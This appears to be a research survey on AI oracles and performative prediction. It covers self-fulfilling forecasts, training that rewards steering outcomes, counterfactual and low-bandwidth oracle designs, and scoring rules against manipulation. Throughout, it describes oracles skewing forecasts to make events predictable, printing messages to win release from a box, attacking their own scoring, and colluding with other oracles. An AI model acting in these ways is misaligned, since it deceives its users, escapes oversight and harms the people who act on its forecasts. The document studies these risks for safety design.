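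Sometimes no forecast would be accurate once reported. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* gives the example of a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 infections is above 50%. If distancing always works and infections always soar without it, every forecast is wrong, because a forecast of 50% or less leads to many infections and a higher one leads to few. This can happen only when people's response jumps suddenly at some forecast, since a continuous function $f$ from the forecast to the resulting probability always has at least one fixed point.

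Hudson describes a hospital with a rule of this sort. Its intensive-care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of death is above 70%. One group of patients has a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it. A forecaster that minimizes its expected penalty under the quadratic rule will report exactly 70%, the highest figure that doesn't trigger the extra care. Its expected penalty is then 0.13, compared with at least 0.41 for any report that does trigger it. Without the extra care, about 90 of every 100 such patients die, compared with about 20 if they had received it.

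An inspector could catch this at the hospital by comparing forecasts with outcomes, since patients given a 70% risk of death would die 90% of the time. The comparison wouldn't work for an oracle that sticks to fixed points. If a newspaper's AI forecast a 90% chance of a run at each of a hundred banks like the one above, about 90 of them would suffer runs, so its forecasts would look very well calibrated.

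Perdomo proves a more general result. A forecaster that can choose its numbers partly at random can always find, without excessive computation, forecasts that match the outcomes on average, however people respond to them. He also shows that such forecasts can pass every test of calibration and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. An observer who saw only the forecasts and the outcomes might conclude that the forecaster was very good and had no influence on events. A record of well-calibrated forecasts is therefore weak evidence that an oracle isn't influencing what happens.

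### Which kinds of training reward steering

Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a start-up building a machine to predict everything from the weather to elections. An intern points out that if everybody uses it, its answers will shape events. The founder replies that the machine will still be an impartial observer that answers as well as it can and leaves people to react as they like. The intern objects that the machine will often have several valid predictions to choose from, each leading to a different future, and something has to determine which one it gives.

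Whether a model learns to exploit its influence on outcomes depends mostly on how it is trained. A model that learns only from past events can't gain from that influence during training, because the outcomes were settled before it made its forecasts, so $f$ is flat for every question in its training data.

Developers currently train language models to forecast in this way. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes forecasting agents trained by reinforcement learning on questions whose answers are already known, with the quadratic penalty as the main reward. It proves that honest probabilities are optimal under its training objective, provided no information about the outcomes leaks into the material the agents may consult. The proof can leave out performative effects because a forecast about last year's election can't change the result.

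This changes if the model keeps learning from live forecasts. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) notes that the same feedback occurs in "self-evolving" language-model systems, whose deployment affects the data they are later trained on. Whether such a system learns to steer outcomes depends on a technical detail that Oesterheld and colleagues work out in an appendix.

The usual training method, gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts a model's internal settings in whatever direction would have improved its score. In its ordinary form, it treats the observed outcome as given and moves the model's report toward it. If the bank-run AI starts by announcing 70%, runs occur 71.8% of the time, so training raises the report slightly and keeps raising it until it reaches 90%. If the AI starts at 50%, the report drifts down to 10%. The report never settles at 100%, because runs then occur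 only 94.6% of the time and training lowers the report again.

Policy-gradient methods, which are common in reinforcement learning, instead have the system try various reports and reinforce the ones that score well, whatever the reason. Reporting 100% scores 0.89 on average and reporting 10% scores 0.82, so with enough exploration the AI learns to predict disaster with certainty, even if nobody programmed it to consider its effect on depositors.

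Ordinary gradient descent is clearly the safer of the two because it doesn't select a fixed point for its score, but it can still settle at a bad one. Armstrong simulated an oracle that ignores its own influence and reports the average of the outcomes it has seen so far. On a deliberately awkward response curve, 69.3% of 1,000 runs settled at a fixed point with an expected penalty of 16, although another fixed point had a penalty of 1. The remaining runs got stuck at the edge of the permitted range. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a point near the performative optimum if the penalty function is well behaved and the world responds weakly enough to changes in the model. The world might respond too strongly to an oracle that a whole government relies on.

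Hudson lists four ways in which a model could come to steer even though nobody trains it on the effects of its forecasts:

1. The model carries out a search. It compares possible reports by their expected scores and gives the best one, either because its designers built it that way or because it learned to.
2. Something other than gradient descent selects between models. Examples are training methods that breed from the most successful members of a population, and competition between firms.
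3. The model learns from historical data alone, but generalises in an unwanted way once its forecasts can affect events.
4. Developers produce powerful models by some process that doesn't rely on gradients.

A ministry can unintentionally select oracles that influence what they predict, even if every oracle learned only from old records. Suppose it tests ten oracles every year and renews the contracts of the most accurate. If one happens to phrase its forecasts in a way that makes officials more cautious, and caution makes the toll easier to predict, that oracle will keep its contract. Krueger and colleagues tested a related effect in small experiments in 2020.

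The first and third are harder to assess. On old records, a model that gives its best estimate and a model that gives whatever answer would score highest produce identical answers, so the training data can't be used to distinguish them. Their answers differ only when people start acting on the forecasts. The fourth is mainly a reminder that the reassuring facts about gradient descent may not hold for other training methods.

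Hudson's list concerns unintended steering, so it leaves out a fifth way, which is that developers might want the system to steer. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the field's aim as finding algorithms whose models work well on the data that the models bring about. This can be sensible for a lender, since a loan model that leads to more predictable repayments may suit both lender and borrower. But giving the same objective to a general oracle that answers a government's questions would reward it for steering the country.

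There is little evidence that real systems do any of this. Hudson trained small networks to forecast the results of eight possible actions for a simulated decision-maker, and deliberately let the training reward them for influencing its choice. The networks became more accurate about the chosen action. After an early improvement, they became much less accurate about the actions in general, and the decision-maker's gains levelled off. So, at least in a toy setting, models do learn to influence the decision-maker's choice when training rewards them for it. The experiment wasn't designed to test whether they would learn this without that reward.

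A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no direct measurement of a language model adjusting its forecasts to influence outcomes. The nearest result comes from *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), which asked language models how they would behave in nine kinds of test, such as whether they would give way under pressure, and compared the answers with what they did. The models' direct descriptions of themselves barely predicted their behaviour (correlation 0.04). Training a model on its own record improved some narrow predictions, but it also changed the behaviour being predicted. This is a performative effect of a sort, since the model is forecasting itself, but it doesn't show that the model changed its behaviour in order to be right.

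A direct test would need readers who act on the forecasts. An experimenter could ask a model for the probability of the same event twice, once when a decision-maker will see the answer and once when nobody will. An honest forecaster's two answers might also differ, because the answer affects the event, so the experimenter would have to know $f$ well enough to identify the available fixed points. The experimenter could then check whether the model kept choosing the most predictable fixed point or gave a probability beyond it.

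## Oracles rewarded only for answers nobody reads, or limited to short answers

An oracle has no reason to influence people through an answer nobody will read, but such an answer is useless. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose hiding only a few answers, chosen at random, and rewarding the oracle for those alone. In their other design, people read every answer, but the oracle has to pick each one from a short list.

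Both designs start from a pessimistic model. The oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, and its box is perfect, so it can affect the world only through what it prints. Most of its possible outputs end the episode. At least one output, *e*, leads somebody to release the oracle, and release brings the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises reward will print *e*. The model includes no explanation of how such a message would work and no proof that one exists. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume one because a design that is safe against the worst oracle should also be safe against weaker ones.

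Operators could switch the oracle off before anyone looks at its answer. It would then gain nothing by printing *e*, but it would also gain nothing by telling the truth.

### How the erasure works

A counterfactual oracle, which earns rewards only on occasions when nobody reads its answer, has a reason to be accurate again. In the health ministry, it would work like this:

1. The ministry asks for next year's death toll, and the oracle prints a number.
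2. A random draw decides, with a probability of perhaps 1%, to hide the number. This is the erasure event, $E$.
3. If $E$ doesn't happen, the operators switch the oracle off with a reward of zero, and only then read the number.
4. If $E$ happens, nobody ever reads the number. A year later, a program compares it with the recorded toll and rewards the oracle for its accuracy.

Let $F$ be the toll, $o$ the oracle's report and $S$ a proper scoring rule. The indicator $I_E$ equals 1 if the erasure happens and 0 otherwise. The reward is $I_E\,S(F,o)$, and its expected value is

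$$P(E)\cdot\mathbb{E}[S(F,o)\mid E].$$

The oracle can't affect the draw, so it can raise this only by scoring well in the erased cases. In those cases nobody has seen $o$, so the toll doesn't depend on it, and the best report is $\mathbb{E}(F\mid E)$, the expected toll given that the forecast stays hidden.

Printing *e* no longer earns the oracle a high reward. In 99 cases out of 100, someone reads the message, but by then the oracle is off and its reward is fixed at zero. In the remaining case, nobody reads it, and the marking program scores the plea for internet access as a very poor estimate of the death toll.

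One of the paper's scoring rules gives the oracle $F^2-(F-o)^2$ points, which is a proper rule as long as the oracle can't influence $F$. But an exactly correct forecast scores $F^2$, so a correct forecast of 60,000 deaths scores four times as much as a correct forecast of 30,000. An oracle that could influence the toll would therefore have an incentive to increase it. The rule depends on erasure to remove that influence.

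The oracle also loses any reason to search for self-fulfilling forecasts. It would report 11,300 deaths only if it expected about that many in a year when the ministry saw no forecast, not because the number might prompt officials to seal off a province. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) adds that people who ask about future dangers usually want the forecast to prove false. A forecast of 60,000 deaths is useful if it leads the ministry to buy vaccines and only 30,000 people die.

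### A forecast for a world that did not hear it

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design with a neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the forecast, company $i$ made a profit of $26-i$. When the public saw it, the company made 70% of that baseline plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from erased episodes, in which nobody saw the forecast.

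The oracle's error on the erased forecasts fell to zero, so it forecasts what a company would make if nobody read the forecast. For a company with a baseline of 6, that is 6. When the public reads this forecast, the company makes $0.7\times6+0.6\times6=7.8$. A forecast that stayed correct after publication would have to satisfy $x=4.2+0.6x$, which gives 10.5.

Every company with a baseline above zero does 30% better than its published forecast. By the paper's formula, the average squared error on published forecasts should level off at about 19, no matter how long training lasts.

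The experiment illustrates the design but hardly tests it, because the network had only 26 things to learn and nothing in its training could have taught it to influence anyone.

How much the discrepancy matters depends on the question. An investor who wants to know next year's profit gets a number 23% too low. A ministry deciding whether to respond to an epidemic mostly wants to know what will happen if it carries on as before, and the unread forecast is close to that. It becomes less close as the ministry relies more on the oracle. If every budget is based on the oracle's forecasts, officials who don't receive one may commission emergency studies or buy vaccines as a precaution, and the unread forecast includes the effects of these unusual measures.

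*Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a version that needs no reward. A program reads a series of observations and predicts the next one, always assuming that it has just received a message announcing an erasure. Armstrong suggests also running the program without that assumption and comparing the two predictions. The difference between them indicates how much the forecast could influence the outcome. For the company above, the difference would be 4.5 if the program found the self-confirming forecast of 10.5. Operators would be wise to have another program make the comparison, because the design is meant to keep people from reading predictions like the second one.

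*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the "planning world", the model the system uses to work out its answer, so nobody has to throw away real answers. This suits a system whose designers wrote the planner themselves, but it is less clear where engineers would put an imaginary erasure in a trained network.

### Ordinary training with some answers held back

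*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) describes the oracle as a supervised learner that keeps learning while in use, from correct answers produced without its influence. In this description, "erasure" just means that the current question has become a training example.

Unusually, the draw takes place after the oracle has answered, an idea Dai takes from Paul Christiano's essay *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. If the system can't predict the draw, its training cases can't differ noticeably from the cases in which people rely on it, so good behaviour in training carries over to those cases. Christiano thinks this is more protection than most applications need, but he values it as a method that adds fairly little overhead and should still work in extreme cases.

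Erasing answers to live questions also helps with a weakness of oracles trained on old records, in which no forecast affected an outcome. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* explains that such an oracle might later predict either the world as it will actually develop or the world as it would have developed without the forecast. Erasing the answers helps train it to predict the second. If an oracle predicted the public outcome for the company above, it would report 10.5, the marking program would compare that with 6, and training would correct the oracle.

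Rewarding an oracle only for unread answers fails if the oracle can tell which answers will count toward its reward. During an epidemic, a minister would be tempted to overrule the random draw and read an answer meant to stay unread. An oracle could then learn that its answers to urgent questions never count, and nothing in its training would determine how it answered them.

Rare erasures also mean little training data. If the ministry asks 1,000 questions a year and erases 1% of the answers, only ten answers a year are scored, and each score may take another year to arrive. Participants in *Problems with counterfactual oracles*, an online discussion of the design, worried that the zero rewards for the other 990 answers would mislead a system that learns from its past rewards. Under a squared-error penalty, for example, a perfect forecast also gets a reward of zero. One participant proposed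 skipping the learning step whenever people read the answer, which seems to solve the problem.

The oracle still gets few marks to learn from, since only erased answers are marked. Pre-training on old records helps. The ministry could also erase half the answers instead of 1%, but it would then have to do without half its forecasts.

Someone in the same discussion suggested that an untrained oracle might print an escape message by accident while trying out answers. One reply was that the chance is infinitesimal because nothing pushes the search toward such a message. That is convincing for a program that prints random characters, but less so for a language model trained on a great deal of persuasive writing. Even so, a model that prints only a number can't do much harm this way.

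### Who marks the hidden answers

Dai first wrote that tampering and self-confirming predictions couldn't happen if nothing but a simple, secure program read the hidden answer. Alex Turner objected that this program runs on a physical machine in the same world as the oracle, so its scores aren't independent of what the oracle does. Dai replied that operators could store the oracle's answer in a memory buffer, obtain the correct answer separately and have the program calculate only the distance between the two.

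Christiano added that gradient descent wouldn't favour attacks on the marking. A model might still acquire a goal in training that gives it a reason to attack, but that is a separate problem. Dai later changed his mind about his original claim, reasoning that even an oracle that wants to minimise its true error, rather than the error the program records, could do so by changing the event it had predicted. Engineers would need an oracle that minimises its error while behaving as if it couldn't influence the correct answer, which he thought was a rather unnatural kind of agent to expect from training.

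For numerical forecasts, I don't expect the subtraction to be the weak point, since a string of digits can do very little to interfere with it.

The death certificates behind the recorded toll are more exposed. Dai also points out that the oracle might foresee a hostile government or another AI taking over the scoring of its answers, and so give whatever answers that future scorer would reward.

The more freely an oracle can write, the harder its answers are to score safely. In *Contest*, Armstrong's 2019 call for questions to put to an oracle, Dai suggested asking for the best Alignment Forum posts of some future period. A machine-learning model would then compare the oracle's text with the posts people actually wrote. Dai warned that the oracle might write text designed to attack the comparison model, in which case the operators would need a cruder measure of similarity.

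### Questions that only an experiment can settle

Some answers can't be scored unless somebody acts. A counterfactual oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment will work only if doctors still test the treatment after the oracle's answer is erased, and the program receives the result.

This makes it hard to ask about drastic policies. Suppose the ministry asks how many people would die if it sealed off the worst-hit province. To score the answer, it has to commit to sealing the province whenever the draw erases the forecast. A random number would then trigger an extreme intervention that nobody had judged wise. If the ministry secretly intends to break the commitment, a capable oracle will forecast the result of whatever the ministry intends to do instead.

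*Contest* gives a milder example, in which a funder choosing among a million research projects asks the oracle which one would most consistently beat a random rival. If the answer is erased, the funder picks two projects at random, pays for both and compares them a year later. An oracle that already reasons well about expected rewards could answer the question, but one that had to learn from its scores would struggle, because with a 1% chance of erasure, the funder would test the project it named only about once in 50 million questions.

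According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best ideas for counterfactual oracles were to ask what people would have achieved if they had done the work themselves. This avoids the difficulty. The ministry could ask for the report that its epidemiologists would write after six months of study. If the draw erases the answer, they do the study and write the report. Otherwise, the ministry gets the report six months early, which matters a lot in an epidemic, even though the report is no better than what its own staff could produce.

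### Choosing from a list

The low-bandwidth oracle relies on a list of permitted answers instead of erasures. Its operators write the list and try to make sure that no answer on it could lead to the oracle's release. The list might contain only "yes" and "no". If the operators want general text, they can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones, though it is hard to see how they could make that estimate for an oracle much cleverer than themselves.

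Armstrong and O'Rourke also require the oracle to maximize only the reward for its next answer, so it has no incentive to steer users with a long series of short replies.

Since people read every answer, the oracle can still influence the outcome. Suppose it has to name which of three shares will rise most in a week, and it earns 1 point if its choice comes first, half a point for second place and nothing for third. If the oracle named none of them, the shares would rise by 5%, 4% and 1%. If being named adds half a percentage point to a share's rise, the oracle can earn the full point only by naming the first share, so it does. If being named adds six percentage points, whichever share the oracle names will come first, so it has no reason to prefer the one that would have won without its help.

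Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if announcing an answer doesn't change which answer is best. The first version of the share question passes this test, and the second fails. To apply the test, operators need to know roughly how people will react, which is easier for a minor share tip than for a forecast that a whole government acts on.

A low-bandwidth oracle can help with the million research projects more directly. The oracle names one project, and the funder pays for that project and another chosen at random, then rewards the oracle according to how much better its choice did. Choosing among a million projects takes about 20 bits, enough for two or three letters of ordinary computer text. People wrote every entry on the list, so the oracle composes nothing itself.

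Limiting an oracle to a short list of answers doesn't help if one of them is dangerous. A commenter on *Contest* imagined an oracle choosing among courses of action when a hostile AI was about to emerge. One option would stop the hostile AI. Another would let the hostile AI win, and that AI would then give the oracle the maximum reward. The oracle would recommend the second option, which takes only one word. It would do so even if it maximized only the current episode's reward, provided the takeover came before the episode ended.

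### When there is more than one oracle

Suppose operators are confident that any five-bit message is safe, which allows 32 different answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and a second oracle for the other five. This is safe if they can check the first half, reward that oracle and shut it down before they start the second. If they can only mark the two halves together, each oracle may supply half of a dangerous ten-bit message, and both get the reward when it works. Two answers that are safe separately may be dangerous in combination. This collusion is also easy if the second oracle can see what the first one wrote, since it only has to finish the message.

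Counterfactual oracles have a different problem: their forecasts can mislead if people ask a second oracle whenever the first one's answer is erased. Suppose 60,000 people will die if the ministry sees no forecast, and 30,000 if it reads "60,000" and buys vaccines. Each oracle's answer has a 1% chance of being erased before anyone reads it. Because the first oracle is rewarded only when its answer is erased, it has to predict a world in which the ministry almost always reads the second oracle's warning, so its best forecast is 30,300 deaths. In 99 cases out of 100, the ministry reads that forecast, decides that no extra vaccine is needed, and 60,000 people die.

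Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid repeating a question after an erasure. In the discussion *Oracle paper*, someone asked why the oracle couldn't assume that all its future answers would go unread too. The reply was that the oracle would then base every answer on an extremely improbable world. If each erasure has a 1% chance, ten in a row have a probability of one in $10^{20}$, and the people in that world would probably be behaving very oddly.

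A ban inside one ministry doesn't apply to other organizations. If a bank and a newspaper run their own oracles and erase answers at different times, each oracle learns from outcomes that the other's forecasts can still influence. To prevent this, both oracles would have to use the same random draw to decide when answers are erased, or each would have to assume that nobody reads any oracle's answers.

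Asking for long messages creates other dangers. In one entry in *Contest*, people promised that after an erasure they would spend a week finding out what they wished they had known, then write it down. The oracle had to predict that message. If a hostile AI took control during the week, it could write the message instead, and readers in the ordinary world might receive instructions for building that AI. If the people in the erased week were also using oracles, such messages could be passed back in steps from decades in the future.

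Commenters found that the chain can be broken by not using oracles with an *N*-day horizon for *N* days after any erasure. A single step remains possible, but only if the hostile AI arises within the forecast period and is willing to spend effort on a world that, from its own point of view, never happened.

Two erased oracles might cooperate without communicating. When the first oracle's answer is erased, people still read the second one's answer 99% of the time. The second could use its answer to get somebody to build a machine that gives the first full marks, and the first could do the same in return. Neither gives up anything it values, because each is scored only when its own answer is erased. They lose marks only if both answers are erased, which happens in 1% of the cases where each is scored.

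This bargain requires each oracle to expect that a similar system will reason the same way. An oracle that considered only what its own answer causes wouldn't start the bargain, but it would benefit from joining if it knew that the other had already committed itself and that the resulting machine would reward only a manipulative answer. A commenter on *Oracle paper* described a related worry that an oracle might treat its own harmful answer as evidence that earlier oracles also gave harmful answers, and that one of them may therefore already be free and about to release it.

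One proposed fix is to have the oracle first assume that it, and anything that reasons as it does, will give some fixed, harmless answer. It works out how other oracles would respond to that answer, then chooses its real answer as though their choices were already settled. Designers could build this into a system whose reasoning they had written themselves, but nobody has shown how to train a neural network to do it. Limiting the length of the answer is more practical, because an answer as short as a death toll rounded to the nearest thousand can't contain the design of a machine.

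### An oracle that does not model itself

A simpler-sounding proposal is to stop the oracle from modelling itself. If its model of the world doesn't include its own forecasts, it can't work out what they would cause, so it can't choose them for their effects.

The oracle may still know about other accurate forecasters. Suppose it builds a story of the coming year and revises any part that seems implausible. Suppose it also knows that the ministry consults a machine whose forecasts nearly always come true. A story in which that machine is wrong looks implausible, so the oracle changes either the forecast in the story or the events that follow until the two agree. It has then found a self-fulfilling forecast without considering its own influence. The machine might be a rival, or it might be the oracle itself, since *Underspecification of Oracle AI* says an oracle could fail to recognise itself.

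Repeated use can have the same result. Suppose an oracle without a self-model forecasts a profit of 6 for the company in the experiment. The public's reaction raises the expected profit to 7.8, and the oracle learns of the change. When asked again, it forecasts 7.8, which raises the expected profit to 8.88, and the next forecast raises it to about 9.53. The forecasts approach 10.5, the self-fulfilling value, although the oracle only reported what the latest evidence suggested.

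Telling the oracle to assume that it doesn't exist isn't enough either. If the question is important, the oracle may infer that people in such a world would build another oracle to answer it, and then try to predict that oracle's answer. A safer instruction is to assume that oracles exist but that nobody reads or acts on their forecasts. A counterfactual oracle answers nearly the same question, but here nobody can score the answer unless people really do leave the forecasts unread.

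## Scoring and reporting rules that remove the choice between outcomes

Operators score a counterfactual oracle only on forecasts that nobody uses. A health ministry that wants to read and act on every forecast needs another way to keep the oracle from favouring whichever future is easiest to predict. Researchers have tried changing how the oracle learns, how it is scored, and what form its answers take.

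### Training with the outcome held fixed

Let $S(p,q)$ be the expected score of a report $p$ when the true probability is $q$. An oracle that accounts for its own influence looks for the report that maximises $S(p,f(p))$, where $f(p)$ is the probability of the event once people have heard $p$. Changing the report then also changes the probability it describes.

Stable training separates the two. The oracle announces $p_t$, which makes the true probability $f(p_t)$. Training freezes that probability and looks for the report that would have scored best against it. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the best report is the frozen probability itself, so the next report is

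$$p_{t+1}=f(p_t).$$

The oracle announces the new report, people react, and the cycle repeats. The report can stop changing only where $f(p)=p$, which is an honest fixed point. Perdomo and colleagues call such a report performatively stable, meaning that it is the best report about the world that results from announcing it.

This procedure never compares fixed points with each other. In the bank-run example, the starting report alone determines whether the oracle ends at 10% or 90%, and the third fixed point, 60%, is the tipping point between them. Near 10%, a one-point change in the report moves the true probability by 0.4 points, so the gap between the report and the fixed point shrinks each round, whereas near 60% the same change moves it by about 1.2 points, so the gap grows. An oracle that starts at 59% therefore ends up forecasting that the bank will probably survive, and one that starts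 at 61% ends up forecasting a run, though both forecasts are accurate.

Treutlein and Hudson's *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* describes the procedure as a game between two parts of one oracle. One part picks the report that scores best against the oracle's current beliefs, and the other updates the beliefs to fit the report. If neither part can do better by changing alone, the report is a fixed point. But if the first part can predict how the second will respond, it goes back to maximising $S(p,f(p))$ and exaggerates again, so the benefit of the procedure is lost.

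Stable training may not converge. If each percentage point added to the forecast lowered the true probability by one point, so that $f(p)=1-p$, a report of 80% would produce a probability of 20%, a report of 20% would produce 80%, and the reports would alternate forever. Moving the report only a small part of the way toward the resulting probability each time makes it settle at 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under the quadratic rule, small steps converge if training starts close enough to a fixed point and $f$ is smooth there and less steep than one for one.

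Small steps don't help when the response to a forecast changes abruptly. In the intensive-care example, a forecast above 70% triggers extra care, which cuts the risk of death from 90% to 20%. Training pushes a forecast below 70% up towards 90% and one above 70% down towards 20%, so, as Hudson notes, the forecast keeps crossing 70% and never converges.

Developers can also undo the method without noticing. Policy-gradient methods, which reinforce whatever scored well, bring back the reward for influence. A search over training set-ups can do the same. If a developer runs a hundred set-ups that all freeze the outcome and keeps the one whose oracle collected the highest total score, the search rewards set-ups in which the oracle has somehow learned to steer the outcome.

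Where it works, stable training removes the reward for exaggeration and for predictable disasters, but it doesn't ensure that the fixed point is good. Treutlein and Hudson think such an oracle could be safer if there is only one fixed point and it is safe, or if a fixed point picked at random would probably be safe. They would still rather ask only about things the oracle can't influence.

The strange forecast of 11,300 deaths came true only because officials sealed off a province to match it. The ministry could improve its odds of avoiding such a forecast by starting from the toll it would expect without any forecast. The oracle would then reach 11,300 only if a more ordinary forecast had already brought the toll close to that number.

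### Asking about each action separately

An oracle's forecast affects the death toll through how people respond to it. The ministry could therefore ask for separate forecasts of the toll if it vaccinates, if it closes schools, and if it does nothing. Once the action is fixed, the forecast can do little to change the toll.

The forecasts help decide which action the ministry takes, and only the forecast for that action gets a score. Hudson introduces this problem with an example from Othman and Sandholm's *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). Action 1 has a 50% chance of a good outcome, and action 2 has a 25% chance. The decision-maker takes whichever looks better. The forecaster earns the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened.

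| Report on action 1 | Report on action 2 | Action taken | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | 25% (honest) | 1 | −0.69 |
| 20% | 25% (honest) | 2 | −0.56 |

The first score is $\ln 0.5$. The second is $0.25\ln 0.25+0.75\ln 0.75$, which is higher because action 2 will probably fail, making its outcome easier to predict. The forecaster therefore gains by understating the better action's chance of success. It risks nothing by doing so, because nobody takes action 1 and the false report is never tested.

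Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike, whether the log score or any other, can guarantee that a decision-maker who always takes the action that looks best will choose the one she would really prefer.

Suppose the hospital replaces the intensive-care unit's 70% threshold with two questions: how likely is this patient to die without extra care, and how likely with it? The honest answers are 90% and 20%. Under the quadratic rule, the forecaster's expected penalty is 0.16 if doctors give the care and 0.09 if they don't. So it reports 90% without the care and, say, 95% with it. The doctors then withhold care that would have saved most of these patients.

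An inspector who compared forecasts with outcomes could catch the hospital's single false forecast, but not this one, because it describes a treatment that no patient received. The forecast of 90% that the doctors act on is accurate, since 90% of the patients die.

Two older remedies avoid the impossibility result, but both have drawbacks. Chen and colleagues (2011) have the decision-maker take every action with some probability, so that any forecast might be scored. The ministry would then occasionally have to seal off the province at random. Very small probabilities are easier to accept, but a model would need enormous amounts of training data to learn from them. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) let the forecaster choose the action and reward the forecaster in proportion to how good the result is. This requires the ministry to write down everything it values, and it makes the oracle into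 the agent that the ministry was trying not to build.

### Scoring forecasters against one another

Hudson's joint scoring rule uses at least two forecasters. Each one's score is its own ordinary score minus the average of the others':

$$S_i = s(p_i,o) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} s(p_j,o),$$

where $s$ is any strictly proper rule that treats outcomes alike, $p_i$ is forecaster $i$'s report for the action taken, $o$ is the outcome, and $n$ is the number of forecasters.

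The quadratic rule makes it easy to see what the subtraction does. For a report $r$, the expected penalty is $(r-q)^2+q(1-q)$, and steering pays because it shrinks the second term. Two forecasters face the same event, so that term is the same for both and cancels. Forecaster 1's expected score is

$$(r_2-q)^2-(r_1-q)^2.$$

It can do well only by being closer to the truth than its rival. An easier event helps both equally, which is worth nothing.

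The decision-maker also needs a rule for handling disagreement between forecasters. In Hudson's main version, she believes the most favourable forecast for each action and then takes the action that looks best. Forecasters have a reason not to exaggerate, because anyone whose inflated forecast persuades her is then scored on it.

If both of the hospital's forecasters tell the same lie as before, 90% without the care and 95% with it, they tie and score zero. If one of them switches to the honest forecast of 20% with the care, the doctors give the care. The honest forecaster makes no error and the other is off by 75 points, so the honest one scores $0.75^2$, or about 0.56. This is better than the zero from tying, so the lie is no longer stable.

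Hudson proved that, with two or more forecasters, honest reporting by all of them is an equilibrium, meaning that no forecaster can improve its expected score by changing only its own reports. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the action she would have chosen if she had known the true probabilities. The proof assumes that every forecaster knows those probabilities for every action, that the forecasters reach an equilibrium, and that the decision-maker has consistent preferences and sticks to her rule.

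The scores always add up to zero, and in equilibrium each forecaster expects a score of zero, so a dishonest equilibrium cannot exist if any forecaster in it could expect to earn more. If one forecaster has led the decision-maker to choose a poor action by overstating how good it is, another can report honestly on that action without changing the decision and expect a score above zero. If a forecaster has understated how good the best action is, another can report honestly on it, get the decision-maker to take it, and also expect a score above zero.

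Hudson also proves that no other kind of symmetric rule can do this. An incentive for honest conditional forecasts is therefore unlikely to arise by accident, and developers would have to build it in.

The guarantee is weaker for actions that nobody takes, since a forecaster neither gains nor loses by being honest about them. One variant of the rule gives forecasters a strict reason to be honest about every action by always taking an action on which they disagree. Perfect forecasters never disagree, but with real ones the ministry might seal off a province because two oracles differed in the third decimal place. A more usable variant picks at random among actions that the decision-maker would be willing to take anyway, which rewards honesty about all of those actions and never requires her to risk taking a terrible one.

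### The toy experiment

Hudson tested the joint rule in the same simulated world where networks trained alone had learned to influence the decision-maker's choice. The world has eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation, and a randomly initialised neural network sets the true probabilities. The decision-maker has random preferences and is more likely to take actions whose forecast outcomes it prefers.

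Hudson trained other networks against copies of themselves. In one version, the copy made identical forecasts. In the other, dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, made the two forecasts differ slightly. Both versions grew more accurate, for the action taken and across all eight actions, and the decision-maker's gains kept rising after they had levelled off for the networks trained alone. The differences from the networks trained alone were statistically significant.

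A second experiment started with networks that had already learned to manipulate. Hudson compared the two kinds of competition with blocking the training signal that ran through the decision-maker's choice, which amounts to stable training. Competition against an identical copy worked about as well as blocking the signal, while competition against a slightly different copy removed more of the manipulation and worked faster.

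The formula predicts the tie between the first two. A network always draws with an identical copy of itself, whichever action is taken, so it can't gain by changing the decision. Training can therefore improve only the forecast for the action taken, as in stable training. The joint rule adds something only when the forecasters differ.

The experiment supports the claim that the joint rule cancels the reward for influence, but it couldn't show how two highly capable forecasters would treat each other.

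### How the competition could fail

The theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the same things, and Hudson leaves relaxing that assumption to future work. Suppose two oracles know that plan A has a 50% chance of keeping the toll below 40,000. Plan B has a 40% chance, but only the first oracle knows this, and the second reports 10%. If the first oracle is honest, the ministry picks plan A and both oracles score zero. If it claims 51% for plan B, the ministry picks plan B. The first oracle's forecast is then off by 11 percentage points and its rival's by 30, which gives the first an expected score of about 0.08. The first oracle therefore gains by steering the ministry to the worse plan, because its rival knows less about that plan.

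Averaging the forecasts would prevent this lie. To get plan B chosen, the first oracle would have to claim more than 90% for it, and its error would then be larger than its rival's. Hudson proves that averaging works for two fully informed forecasters if the decision-maker's preferences satisfy a standard condition called independence. With three or more, all of them might understate the best action so badly that a single honest report could not get it chosen. In an earlier version of the paper, Hudson proposes either letting forecasters work together to expose the others or occasionally leaving a randomly chosen forecaster out of the average.

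Forecasters that learn in small steps might never reach an equilibrium. If one of the two that tell the hospital 90% without the care and 95% with it lowers its second figure to 94%, its score doesn't change, because the doctors still withhold the care and that figure still isn't scored. It would have to lower the figure below 90% before being more honest could improve its score. The simulated decision-maker avoided this problem by taking every action with some probability. Hudson also ran a version in which the decision-maker took only actions that looked better than the median, and saw no major change. That is encouraging, but this decision-maker still tries several actions, while a hospital that always gives the treatment with the lower forecast risk does not.

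Collusion is harder to rule out. Because the scores add up to zero, lying together doesn't change the oracles' total. Two oracles that shared some aim outside the scoring could both tell the hospital that the care is useless, and each would expect a score of zero, the same as if both had been honest. The only safeguard for the patients is that either oracle could gain 0.56 by answering honestly while the other lies. Two copies of one model might forgo that gain if each expects the other to give the same answer.

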